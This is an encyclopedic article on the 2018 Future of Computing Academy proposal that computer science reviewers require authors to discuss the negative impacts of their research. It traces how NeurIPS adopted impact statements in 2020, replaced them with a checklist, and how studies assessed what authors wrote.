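# The 2018 proposal that computer science reviewers require papers to discuss negative impacts

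## What the 2018 post proposed and why

*It's Time to Do Something* is a blog post that twelve computing researchers published on 29 March 2018. They asked peer reviewers in computer science to require authors to discuss the likely harms of their research as well as its benefits, and to reject papers and grant proposals that left out the harms. Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, was the lead author. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring authors to include a broadly similar statement. The researchers archived the post as a paper in December 2021, and it now circulates as Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021).

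### Conferences, reviewers and grant applications

Computer scientists treat conferences as at least as important as journals and submit full papers to them, whereas committees in many other fields choose conference talks from abstracts. Seeber and Bacchelli (2017), in *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, describe the usual procedure. Members of a program committee, a panel of researchers in the area, bid for the papers they feel competent to judge, and the organisers use the bids to assign reviewers. The reviewers stay anonymous to the authors. The committee then meets in person or online to decide which papers to include.

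Most conferences seek at least three reviews of each paper, and competition is stiff. *A survey of accepted authors in computer systems conferences* (Frachtenberg and Koster, 2020) covered 56 conferences from 2017, with acceptance rates ranging from 47% down to 9% at KDD, a data-mining conference that Hecht's group mentions by name. At least 40% of the accepted papers with survey responses had been rejected before. Researchers' careers depend heavily on getting papers accepted, so they have good reason to meet whatever conditions reviewers set.

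Applicants for grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US federal agency that funds much academic research, already had to describe how their work could benefit society. NSF judges proposals on "Intellectual Merit" and "Broader Impacts", and may return a proposal without review if it lacks a separate section labelled "Broader Impacts", as Jackson State University (2019) explained in a guide for applicants. NSF's *Broader Impacts* page defines the term as the potential to benefit society. The page's five questions for reviewers cover the likely benefit, the originality of the activities, the plan, the team's qualifications and its resources, but not harm. The emphasis on benefits has continued. In its review of the criteria, the first since 2011 according to Seger (2026), the National Science Board (2025), NSF's governing body, recommended renaming "Broader Impacts" as "Societal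 Benefits".

### Who wrote the post, and in what capacity

The twelve authors belonged to the Future of Computing Academy (FCA), a group of early-career researchers within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society in the field. ACM's president announced the academy in the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM. The academy would govern itself, its members would typically be in their twenties or early thirties when they applied, and membership would be "a service commitment, not an award". Pancake, a later ACM president, described members running pilot projects and working with ACM's leadership to make the successful ones part of ACM's regular practice in her column *Engaging Future Generations of ACM Leaders*.

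The first class had 46 members, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Sun Young Park selected for prestigious ACM initiative* (2017), so the post's twelve authors made up about a quarter of it. Most of the twelve worked at universities in North America and Europe, and a few listed industry employers, including Amazon and IBM. The academy first met in June 2017. Hecht and colleagues recalled that many members agreed there that computing researchers had to do more about the downsides of their inventions. The idea of working through peer review developed over several months of discussion.

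ACM never made the proposal its policy. The authors published it in a series called "FCA Discussions" and stated that posts in the series were meant to spur discussion and were not "final, formal recommendations". But they encouraged reviewers to start with the next paper they reviewed and to cite the post as justification. A reviewer who did so would have had no ACM rule to point to, and would usually have been one of three or more reviewers.

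### The authors' case

The 2018 post argued that computing researchers routinely give a one-sided account of their work, focusing on the good it will do, in papers, grant proposals and press releases. For example, a researcher automating part of a job writes about eliminating "time consuming" tasks, and another studying crowdwork (small online jobs that companies farm out to large pools of people) writes about lower costs, but neither mentions what the workers could lose.

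The authors contrasted this with harms that were already in the news. Mobile phones had caused thousands of additional road deaths. Some crowdwork paid less than the minimum wage. Generated audio and video might threaten democracy, and privacy was declining rapidly. As evidence of the decline in privacy, they cited newspaper reports, less than two weeks old, about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy at the centre of a scandal over the misuse of Facebook data.

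They called the gap between these effects and the field's positive account of itself "a serious and embarrassing intellectual lapse". They compared it to medical researchers describing only the benefits of a treatment and ignoring its side effects, however serious. The comparison helps explain why they turned to peer reviewers. A medical reviewer would treat the omission of side effects as a scientific fault, and they wanted computing reviewers to treat the omission of social harms the same way. The parallel is loose because a clinical trial can record side effects in its own patients, while most social effects of a computing paper come later, through other people's use of it. The authors also anticipated and answered an objection about uncertainty.

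The post supported its claim that researchers rarely discussed harms with familiar examples and the testimony of the comedian Kumail Nanjiani, a star of the television series *Silicon Valley*. Nanjiani had written on Twitter that when he visited technology companies and asked about the dangers of what he saw, people did not have even a rehearsed reply. The post gave no count of how many papers discussed harms.

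*The ethics of computer science* (Gibney, 2018) reported Hecht's publicly stated view that computing risked joining oil and tobacco as industries whose researchers history judges unfavourably. In August 2018, *Confronting demons of the computer age*, published by Axios, quoted a speech from the month before, in which Hecht said his colleagues could tell their grandchildren either that they "were just doing our jobs", like people in those two industries, or that theirs was the generation that took responsibility. This comparison is harsher than the medical one because it implies that researchers are complicit, not just that they leave something out.

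Axios also found support among AI researchers and companies. Jack Clark, then strategy and communications director at OpenAI, called the reluctance to engage with the consequences of research an "abdicating of responsibility that is frankly shocking". Joseph Redmon, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, called it a sign of moral laziness. Redmon had built YOLO, a widely used program that finds objects in images. In *YOLOv3* (2018), his paper on its latest version, he wrote that researchers must at least consider the harm their work might do and think of ways to reduce it. He told Axios that he added the passage after a member of the military approached him at a conference, excited about using the program on drone footage.

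Both men condemned the habit that the post attacked, but Axios did not quote either of them on whether reviewers should reject papers over it. Redmon later gave up computer vision research for fear of misuse, which went further than the FCA had asked anyone to go. In February 2020, Synced (2020) covered the debate over his decision. He has since published in the field again, and his website lists a 2026 conference paper on analysing images of the Earth.

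### What reviewers would require

The 2018 post proposed that reviewers demand, in every paper and proposal, a rigorous discussion of "all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors already described the positive impacts, so the practical change was that reviewers would insist on the negative ones too. For instance, a paper that improved generative models would have to discuss how fake audio and video might harm privacy and democratic debate.

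The authors wanted papers to support claims about impact, good or bad, with citations to research inside or outside computing or to articles in reputable media. They thought reviewers had also been too tolerant of vague, unsupported claims about benefits. A paper could discuss its impacts in a section near the end, next to "Limitations" and "Future Work", with a heading such as "Broader Impacts" or "Societal Impacts". Sections of this kind later became known as broader impact statements. NSF proposals already had such a section, and the authors wrote that reviewers would "simply" insist that it cover harms too. The word "simply" understates the change a little, because reviewers would be asking for something that the NSF's own criteria did not require.

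Nobody can list every effect of an invention, so the proposal depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". The authors suggested starting with a generous, "big tent" reading. As a first test, they proposed that a paper should address any relevant negative impact that had received significant media coverage. They gave blockchains as an example. By 2018 journalists had written about the enormous amounts of electricity that blockchains consume, so a researcher with a new blockchain system would have to discuss energy use and carbon emissions. This would matter most if the system was supposed to help developing countries, many of which expect to suffer badly from climate change.

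The test is attractive because an author and a reviewer can both check it with a news search. It also requires little of researchers whose work is so new that no journalist has noticed its dangers. The authors treated it as a starting point and imagined that each subfield would in time write its own guidelines, perhaps based on ACM's code of ethics. ACM was then revising the code for the first time since 1992 and, as Gibney reported, published the new version that July.

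Researchers would also be expected to say what could be done about the harms. In the post's example, the inventor of a new crowdwork system should ideally design it so that it does not push pay down. Failing that, or in addition, she should say what other technology or law would have to accompany it, such as a minimum wage that covers casual online work, and check that the system is still useful when the workers earn more. The post recommended listing such remedies even where a paper's benefits clearly outweighed its harms. It also applied the duty to research without an obvious public use. For example, it said that people who work on data storage or graphics chips should consider that cheap storage and fast processing encourage companies to collect everything they can about their users.

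### Research that does more harm than good

The authors expected these disclosures to reveal what they called "a deeply uncomfortable truth", that some computing research does more harm than good, at least when considered in isolation. Researchers doing such work would first describe what further research or policy would make its net impact positive, and the authors believed this would be enough in most cases. When no reasonable argument could be made for a net benefit, even counting future remedies, they treated grant proposals and papers differently.

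The post recommended that reviewers be "very critical" of grant proposals whose net impact is likely to be negative. It argued that government agencies spend taxpayers' money and are unlikely to want to fund research that will, on balance, hurt taxpayers. It also argued that nobody is entitled to public funds to pursue an idea, however interesting it is.

The post called papers "a trickier problem". It argued that a conference should publish a paper even if its reviewers and its own authors agree it will do more harm than good, but that the field should judge its members on the projects they choose. Plagiarists have trouble getting or keeping a job, tenure or a promotion, and the post argued that the same should hold for someone who "continuously chooses to conduct anti-social research", however rigorous. It did not specify who would make that judgement, or how many harmful projects would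 count as continuous. Hecht later described a milder pressure, telling Quartz in 2020 that having to disclose negative impacts "over and over again" would affect the choices researchers make.

For papers, the post proposed that reviewers require authors to discuss the harms of their work. Reviewers could reject a paper for hiding a harm, but not because the work was harmful. The post gives the example of a hypothetical paper on predicting illness from people's movements or social media posts. If the paper praised earlier diagnosis but did not mention the tracking of personal data, reviewers would reject it for "inaccurately representing the broader impacts" of the research. To be accepted, it would have to deal rigorously with privacy, security and discrimination. A convincing argument that the work was beneficial overall would be "advisable (although not required)".

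A grant proposal would have to do more. The post gave the example of a team asking NSF for money to develop robots that look after older people and people with physical disabilities at home. Under the old norm, the team's proposal would promise cheaper care and an end to "repetitive" or "time-consuming" tasks for care workers. It would not mention that many of those workers might lose their jobs if the research succeeded. More than a million people worked in home health care in the United States at the time, and their taxes would help pay for research that threatened their income.

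Under the new norm, reviewers would reject that proposal for misrepresenting its impacts. To pass, the team would have to discuss job losses rigorously and argue convincingly that the robots would do more good than harm, either as they stood or after further work that the team described. Reviewers would also reject a proposal that described the losses honestly without making that case.

If the second team did the research anyway, with other funding, and wrote it up for a conference, the honest description would be enough. The post gives a closely similar example, a paper on technology that lets disabled people do alone tasks that once required an employee's help. The researcher has to list the possible loss of jobs and the loss of company that some users may have valued. The authors thought she would probably also choose to suggest a remedy, such as a way to provide social support remotely.

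### Expected results and the role of the press

The authors hypothesised that their rule would have several benefits. Papers would be more rigorous, because claims about impact would no longer draw only on favourable evidence. Researchers who had to write down a harm would have a reason to change the design that caused it, and research on reducing harms would be easier to justify. Computing researchers would give more public support to laws that limit the damage from technology, and would read more social science, the field with expertise on such effects. The authors also expected problems, including boilerplate (generic stock wording), disagreement over what counts as a harm, and some unfairness to the first papers affected.

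Reviewers see only part of the field's research, since much of it goes straight into products or appears online before any review. For this work, the authors wanted technology journalists to ask researchers and companies to list an invention's downsides and suggest technical changes or new policies that might reduce them. If the answers were all positive, the reporter should consider calling other researchers. Some of the twelve authors wanted the press to stop covering unreviewed papers altogether.

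The 2018 post took its model of good practice from Facebook. In December 2017 two of the company's researchers, David Ginsberg and Moira Burke, had published a blog post on whether time spent on social media is bad for people. It covered both good and harmful effects, and what Facebook was doing about the harmful ones. The press called the Facebook post "quietly groundbreaking", but the 2018 post said such work ought to be normal. The 2018 post also conceded that reporters were often well ahead of computer scientists on this subject. Its test for a "reasonable" impact depended on their coverage, since reviewers could require authors to address any harm that the press covered widely.

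## How NeurIPS adopted the idea in 2020 and later changed it

In early 2020, about two years after the post appeared, NeurIPS became one of the first large AI conferences to make authors discuss the harms of their work. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) listed eight changes to the reviewing process. The fifth required authors to include a statement of their work's potential broader impact, covering its "ethical aspects and future societal consequences". They were to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The only reason the organisers gave was to provide "a balanced perspective". The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit.

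### What NeurIPS asked of authors and reviewers

The organisers first planned to include the statements only in the final versions of accepted papers, so that they would not reveal the authors' identities to reviewers. Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, explained this plan in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020). The organisers later told authors to include the statements in the version that reviewers would read, which brought the rule closer to the 2018 proposal's reliance on reviewers.

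In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) said that those whose work was "very theoretical", or so general that they foresaw no particular application, could write that the discussion was not applicable. The organisers supplied a sentence for theoretical papers: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". For other papers, they supplied three sentence openings for authors to complete, on the work's potential benefits, its possible negative consequences and what might happen if the system failed.

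Reviewers had to answer two questions on the subject. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) asked, in question 11 of the review form, whether the authors had "adequately addressed the broader impact of their work", including its negative implications. Reviewers could answer yes, no or only partially. The note to the question repeated the wording of the call and did not define "adequately".

Question 12 asked whether the submission itself raised ethical concerns, for example because its data reinforced unfair bias or because it had "a primary purpose of harm or injury". Reviewers who answered yes were supposed to flag the paper without changing its score. If the area chair (the researcher who oversees a paper's reviews) shared the concern, specialists in ethics and machine learning would examine the paper.

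The FAQ ruled out rejecting a submission solely because of its broader impact statement, but the call allowed the organisers to reject a paper for "ethical considerations", whatever its scientific quality. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) argued in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* that these two provisions invited confusion about what the statement was for. The provisions are consistent if the first is about what authors wrote and the second is about the research they did. Even so, a frank description of a harm could lead a reviewer to flag the paper, which may have worried authors deciding how much to admit. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it plausible that the statements played some part in flagging.

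### The evidence that the post influenced the rule

The best evidence linking the NeurIPS rule to the 2018 proposal is in the conference's FAQ. For authors who wanted "additional motivation and general guidance", NeurIPS recommended a white paper and a blog post by Hecht, along with a guide from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. Nanayakkara and colleagues identify one of Hecht's pieces as the 2018 proposal and the other as a guide to writing the statements. So the organisers knew the proposal and thought it explained why authors should write about harms. But the current version of the FAQ dates from October 2020, months after the organisers announced the rule, and they do not say in it where they got the idea.

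Nanayakkara and colleagues, all three of whom worked at Hecht's university, Northwestern, also wrote that the requirement "mirrored" the call by Hecht's group. "Mirrored" describes a resemblance, not a cause. The resemblance is close, since both texts call for discussion of harms as well as benefits and object to one-sided accounts. The phrase "broader impact" is weaker evidence of influence, because the organisers could have taken it from NSF, which had used it for years. But NSF asked only about benefits, so the demand to discuss negative outcomes must have come from somewhere else.

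Hecht spoke about peer review at a NeurIPS workshop on broader impacts that December. By then he was known for his views on the subject, but the organisers had written the rule long before the workshop.

The program chairs, who run the reviewing, did not credit anyone for the idea in the 2020 call. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, their successors Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) listed "ACM's guidance on reporting negative impacts" among the inspirations for a checklist that replaced the statement. They probably meant the 2018 post. If so, they overstated its standing, since ACM did not adopt it. They were also crediting it as an inspiration for their own checklist, not for the 2020 rule.

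The organisers had other reasons to act. At a town hall in 2019, they suggested that authors might soon have to report the carbon footprint of their models. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute at New York University, told VentureBeat that the new rule might be a response to ethically questionable papers from the previous year. She cited an algorithm that generates comments and could spread misinformation on social media. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), the announcement of the December workshop, also linked the rule to concern about harmful research, including papers that NeurIPS had published. Raji was one of the workshop's organisers, so these two accounts are not fully independent. Critics had also objected to the growing role of Google, OpenAI and Facebook at the conference, and the same call for papers required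 authors to disclose their funding and competing interests.

The documents show that NeurIPS used the post as guidance for authors, but the claim that the post caused the rule is an inference. Most likely, the organisers were already under pressure over particular papers and found a design in the post that they could adapt. They might well have required some kind of statement without it.

### How the two designs differ

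The post's proposal relied on individual reviewers to start with the next paper they received, whereas NeurIPS applied one rule to every submission. This was fairer because an author's chances no longer depended on being assigned a reviewer who had read the post. In other respects, NeurIPS required less than the post had proposed.

| | 2018 post | NeurIPS 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must discuss impacts | Authors of all papers and grant proposals | Authors of all papers, but theorists may write "not applicable" |
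| Support for the claims | Citations to research or reputable media | The call sets no standard |
| Remedies for harms | Authors should suggest some | The call does not mention them |
| A paper that hides a harm | Reviewers reject it | Reviewers can call the statement inadequate, but this alone cannot sink the paper |
| A paper that admits a serious harm | The conference publishes it | The conference may reject it on ethical grounds |

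The last two rows matter most. Under the post's rule, reviewers would reject its hypothetical paper on predicting illness for leaving out the threat to privacy. At NeurIPS, reviewers could answer "no" to question 11, and the conference could still accept the paper on its technical merits. If a paper presented a system whose main purpose is to injure people and gave an honest and thorough account of the injuries, NeurIPS could reject it, while under the post's rule the conference would publish it and leave the field to judge the researcher.

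NeurIPS was therefore more lenient than the post towards papers that didn't discuss negative impacts, and stricter towards research that could cause harm. Under the post's scheme, a researcher with a harmful project protects the paper by disclosing the harms. At NeurIPS in 2020, disclosing them carried a small risk, while saying little carried almost none.

### How authors complied

Roger Grosse, a researcher at the Vector Institute in Toronto, complained that the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues", VentureBeat reported. The length of the statements is a crude indication of how seriously authors took them. The 2020 chairs, quoted by Nanayakkara and colleagues, reported that about 9% of submissions had no impact section and that most had one of about 100 words. NeurIPS received more than 9,400 full submissions that year, so roughly 850 omitted the required section. Accepted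 papers had to include it in the final version.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The example the organisers had recommended was 191 words long. Accepted papers may have had longer statements than submissions because authors expanded them for publication, or because careful authors are more likely to get papers accepted. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model it released that year.

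In about 10% of accepted papers, the authors opted out of discussing any impacts. To measure this, Ashurst and colleagues assumed that any statement of more than 60 words was a real attempt and classified the other 361 by hand. They found 74 of those ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. The rate would have been about 11% if they had counted all 74 and about 7% if they had counted none, so their judgement calls make little difference to the result.

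Subject area made a much larger difference. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 24% for optimisation papers, but only 2% for applications and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Three-quarters of the theory papers still included some discussion, although the rule carried no penalty and the organisers had told theorists that they could skip it. Statements were fairly short in computer vision, the field that Redmon had left for fear of misuse. They averaged 166 words, compared with 223 for language processing papers, even excluding GPT-3's.

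Most authors do not seem to have spent long on their statements. Nanayakkara and colleagues describe a survey of 50 researchers by Abuhamad and Rheault, in which most respondents had spent less than two hours on theirs. Respondents saw the statement as a burden, were unsure how reviewers would assess it and would have liked examples to follow. The sample is small, but the 2021 chairs heard similar requests.

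### From a section to a checklist

The separate section was mandatory for only one year. Before planning the 2021 conference, Beygelzimer and colleagues read authors' survey responses, followed the December workshop and consulted researchers inside and outside the field. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they wrote about it. They therefore created the NeurIPS Paper Checklist, whose questions authors answer and submit with the paper. It extended a checklist on reproducibility (whether other researchers can repeat the results) that the conference had introduced in 2019.

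According to Ashurst and colleagues, the 2021 question on society was "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" It no longer mentioned positive impacts. Authors could now discuss harms anywhere in the paper. The chairs raised the page limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to prioritise societal impacts when using the extra page. But the discussion of harms now had to fit in the same page limit as experiments and proofs, unlike in 2020.

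The chairs also promised to instruct reviewers that authors "should be rewarded, rather than punished" for being open about limitations and harms. The 2021 rules were therefore closer to the 2018 post on openness than the 2020 rules had been, but they were no closer on enforcement, because authors could answer "no" to some questions without risking rejection for it.

The organisers have since described the duty in different ways. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) stated that submissions "are expected to include" a discussion of potential negative impacts. Authors who identified such impacts were also to discuss how to reduce the risks, as the 2018 post had proposed. In its FAQ, NeurIPS (2025) told authors only that they "should still consider" negative impacts and "may include" a discussion of them. The NeurIPS (2026) main track handbook keeps this milder wording.

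The checklist question is firmer than the handbook. Question 10 in the paper template from NeurIPS (2026) asks whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts of the work performed", so positive impacts are included again. But on the web page that explains the checklist, as of April 2026, NeurIPS asked only about negative impacts, and only "if appropriate for the scope and focus of your paper".

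Authors answer question 10 with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify their answer in a sentence or two. The organisers reject papers without review if the checklist is missing, but "No" and "N/A" are generally not grounds for rejection. They also publish the completed checklist with each accepted paper, whereas in 2021 authors could choose whether to include it. A paper that does not discuss harms can therefore still be accepted, but its authors have to say publicly that it doesn't and explain why.

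The instructions for question 10 also limit which papers need a discussion. NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research and asks authors to point out a harm if there is "a direct path" to it. For example, a paper that improves the quality of generative models could mention that people might use them to make deepfakes for disinformation, but a paper on a generic method for optimising neural networks need not mention that it could help people train such models faster.

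The 2018 post and NeurIPS both use generative models as an example of work whose negative impacts should be discussed. But the post would also require that discussion for work on data storage and graphics chips, whose link to harm is about as indirect as the one NeurIPS excuses.

NeurIPS can also still reject research because of its purpose. Its code of ethics excludes work "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". Reviewers and area chairs can refer papers that may violate the code to an ethics committee. The committee can only comment, but in extreme cases the program chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds, according to the NeurIPS handbook.

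### Similar rules at other conferences

The checklist has spread to other conferences. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, 2024) based its paper guidelines on the 2022 NeurIPS checklist. It asked authors whether they had discussed "any potential negative societal impacts", such as disinformation or threats to privacy and fairness, and told reviewers to factor the guidelines into their evaluations.

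ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), likewise took most of its checklist from the 2021 NeurIPS version. It goes a little further in that it also expects authors to discuss "any potential positive or negative societal impacts" and the work's limitations in the paper itself. Under a policy announced in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the completed checklist appears with each accepted paper, starting with EMNLP, one of ACL's main conferences.

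ACL had also influenced NeurIPS, since Beygelzimer and colleagues drew on ethics questions from NAACL, another ACL conference, when they wrote the NeurIPS checklist. Both ICML and ACL Rolling Review name that checklist as their model. The documented connection to the 2018 post is therefore indirect, and it depends on whether the 2021 chairs meant the post when they referred to "ACM's guidance".

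## Whether researchers can foresee and describe the harms of their work

Some critics doubted that computer scientists could do what the 2018 post proposed. Axios quoted a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who wrote that engineers "are not philosophers and should not be placed in this role" because they lack the tools for it. Zhedong Zheng, then a doctoral student at the University of Technology Sydney, told Axios that "bad guys" can always misuse new technologies and that "we cannot control them".

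In its strongest form, the objection is that a general technique has more uses than its inventor can list, and most of them depend on decisions other people have not yet made. The inventor cannot stop any of these uses once the paper is published. Judging how a use would affect wages or elections also takes training that few computer scientists have. A researcher who writes about these effects without that training is guessing, and publishing the guess in a peer-reviewed paper makes it seem more reliable than it is.

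Researchers made similar complaints in 2020, when NeurIPS began to require impact statements. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) quotes one who said, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said they did not feel qualified. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a 2018 essay in which Eytan Adar worried that the results would be closer to "speculative fiction" than to useful observations.

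Zheng's own research shows a weakness in the objection. He worked on re-identification, which lets a computer follow a person from one camera's view to another's. In one sentence, Axios named a frightening use, a government that watches everyone, and a good one, a mother finding her lost child at an amusement park. Zheng may well be right that he cannot prevent such surveillance, but he could still describe it and suggest remedies, which is what the post asked researchers to do.

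### The post's replies

Hecht and colleagues expected the main objection to be that the effects of research are uncertain. They replied that researchers already make uncertain predictions, because a large share of papers and grant proposals promise some benefit to society. They were asking researchers to make such predictions more rigorously.

This is a good answer to anyone who promises benefits. It has less force against a theorist who promises nothing, and an author could avoid it by deleting the promises. Harms are also harder to predict than benefits, because authors choose the benefit they are aiming for and usually know something about that use, while the harm may come from a use they have never studied.

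The proposal also argued that people can predict many uses "with reasonable certainty", even when they would prefer not to. It said it had been obvious for years that driverless vehicles could severely disrupt the job market. It said the same of many harmful uses of social media and of generative adversarial networks, a technique behind many early deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). It added, "If Kumail Nanjiani can do this, so can we." Nanjiani is a comedian, not a social scientist, so this is the proposal's closest answer to the point that computer scientists aren't trained in social science.

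Authors and reviewers might still disagree about whether a particular effect is bad. Hecht and colleagues thought this would rarely matter for papers, because authors would only have to list the effect. They discouraged boilerplate but considered even boilerplate better than the existing situation, where papers "almost never" discussed negative impacts.

### Two of the post's predictions

The post's warnings about deepfakes and driverless vehicles are now more than eight years old. The warning that deepfakes could harm privacy has held up well. In 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The post also warned that deepfakes could harm democracy, but it is much harder to tell how far they have done so and how far they have only given people another way to lie.

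The post also said that driverless vehicles and other automation "may disrupt the careers of hundreds of millions of people". By 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was selling driverless taxi rides in several American cities, but its fleet was far too small to have had an effect on that scale. The possibility was obvious early, as the post claimed, though the timing and size of the effect were not, and by writing "may" the authors did not commit to either.

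This difference matters more for grants than for papers, because reviewers of grant proposals had to weigh harm against benefit. To do that, they would need some idea of the harm's size and timing.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the 2020 NeurIPS statements and found that 19 (6.3%) discussed effects on work and 18 (6%) discussed effects on the media, mainly misinformation and deepfakes. Both counts include statements about benefits, such as higher productivity or better detection of fake news, so the number that warned of harm is lower. These low figures do not show that researchers overlooked harms, because many of the papers had no clear connection to jobs or the media.

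Research on AI-generated music gives a fairer test. Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers*, reviewed 25 prominent papers on generating music, most of them with at least one author from industry. They thought that all 25 could have mentioned unfair competition for human artists, but only seven did. Twelve of the papers had no ethics statement, and only two discussed the imitation of people's voices. Some researchers in the field had already described the threat to musicians, so it is unlikely that the others left it out because they could not foresee it. They may not have looked for harms, or they may have preferred not to mention them.

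### What the 2020 statements contained

Three studies examined how researchers handled the NeurIPS requirement. Abuhamad and Rheault, who worked at the Canadian company Element AI, ran an anonymous online survey and advertised it on social media, email lists and Slack. Of the 50 people who replied, 72% were academics and 74% had submitted a paper to the conference.

About 84% had written their statement with their co-authors and no outside help. Almost half said the task was not challenging. Almost 90% of those who had submitted papers found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statements, yet 43% were confident or very confident that theirs met the requirement. More than 75% believed that the statements had played no part in the decisions, so they may have been confident because they expected no scrutiny.

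When asked what would have helped most, 92% wanted examples, but authors could also copy these as boilerplate. One respondent expected the statements to become "pro forma with time", as authors looked to previous years' papers for "inspiration".

The survey is useful evidence of what researchers felt and did, but its respondents were self-selected, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to answer. Abuhamad and Rheault did not assess whether the confident respondents had written good statements.

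Nanayakkara and colleagues read the statements from accepted papers in random order and grouped passages by theme, stopping at 300 statements because new ones added little. The most common themes included efficiency (30%), bias and fairness (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Several of these are qualities that machine learning researchers already try to improve, and authors often described a technical gain without explaining what it would mean for society. Some used "bias" without making clear whether they meant discrimination or a statistical error.

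The best statements were much more concrete. One team warned that its algorithm, which helps community health workers plan their visits, could encourage clinics to replace those workers with automated calls and texts. Almost two-thirds of the statements identified someone the work might affect, if only by naming a field such as healthcare. Only about 10% mentioned when the effects might occur, and those rarely gave more detail than "immediate" or "long-term".

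Theoretical researchers disagreed about whether they could foresee the consequences of their work. In 27 statements, they wrote that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In 30 others, they acknowledged that their work was theoretical but still described possible consequences, such as better tools for keeping people's online activity private. This suggests that whether researchers describe consequences depends largely on their willingness to speculate, and not only on how far their work is from being applied.

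The sample was large and random enough to give a fair picture of what authors wrote about. But the researchers did not check the statements against the papers, so they could not say which harms the authors had missed.

Ashurst and colleagues, who had collected the statements from every accepted paper, counted words to compare the attention given to benefits and harms. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average, and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. About a fifth of the statements contained no synonym of "negative". The gap was proportionally wider between "strength" (1.3) and "limitation" (0.6).

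Ashurst and colleagues call these counts a "crude proxy". An author who writes that a method could be used in healthcare probably means it as a benefit, but the count doesn't include it, so the true imbalance may be larger. Two-thirds of the papers in their data had an author at a North American institution, while three papers had one at an African institution. Researchers probably find it harder to anticipate harms in places where none of them works.

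None of the three studies measured whether anyone changed their research. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, although they studied ethics flags rather than statements. They took 446 papers that reviewers had flagged at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, and that were withdrawn or rejected, and compared them with later versions. In 217 cases they found no change related to the concern, and in 153 the authors mainly changed how they wrote about it. In the other 76 (17%), the authors changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing identifying details from data or adding safety tests.

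If a reviewer's objection has so little effect, a paragraph that authors write about their own work may have even less. But the study could not count projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag, or harms that they foresaw and avoided before submitting.

### Boilerplate and specific statements

Conferences have supplied some of the boilerplate. Jessica Hullman, in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), reported that ICML required an impact statement but offered a text that authors with little to say could copy. Authors who use it declare that their paper aims to advance machine learning and that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The same text could appear unchanged in a paper on face recognition or one on sorting algorithms, although ICML did warn authors to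 consider first whether something needed discussion.

By contrast, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, wrote a statement that would fit very few other papers. Looped models run text through the same layers repeatedly, which lets them do more computation before producing each word. The researchers considered the risk from their paper minor because they had only analysed existing models. But they warned that their field was moving models' reasoning out of written text, which people can read, into internal states, where "we lose controllability and interpretability". They called for more research on keeping that control before anyone deploys such systems at scale.

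This statement is two short paragraphs in an appendix and has no citations, so it would not fully meet the post's standard. But it names a harm, explains how the research could lead to it and says what should happen first. It also counts against the Hacker News commenter's argument, because a philosopher would have had trouble spotting this danger without an engineer's help.

Answers to the NeurIPS checklist vary in the same way. *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (2026) gives only the justification "There is no societal impact of the work performed", which repeats the checklist's definition of "N/A" and seems odd for a paper about extreme events. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical tests, answered "No" and explained that it briefly discussed a benefit, making it harder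 to manipulate results, but did not address any negative impacts.

*ReviewGuard* (2026), a paper on using language models in peer review, gives both kinds of answer on the same form. Under the question about the code of ethics, it states that no negative societal impacts had been identified. Under the next question, it states that researchers could game the system by arranging citations and that reviewers could rely too heavily on automated scores. The stock answer was wrong, and the authors evidently recognized possible harms when asked about them directly.

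Hecht and colleagues' claim that boilerplate is better than saying nothing is partly right. Barnett and colleagues cite an earlier review of research on generated audio, which found that fewer than 10% of papers discussed any potential negative impact. About 90% of papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2020 included at least an attempt at an impact statement, although not always about harms. The fields and measures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a requirement gets many more authors to write something.

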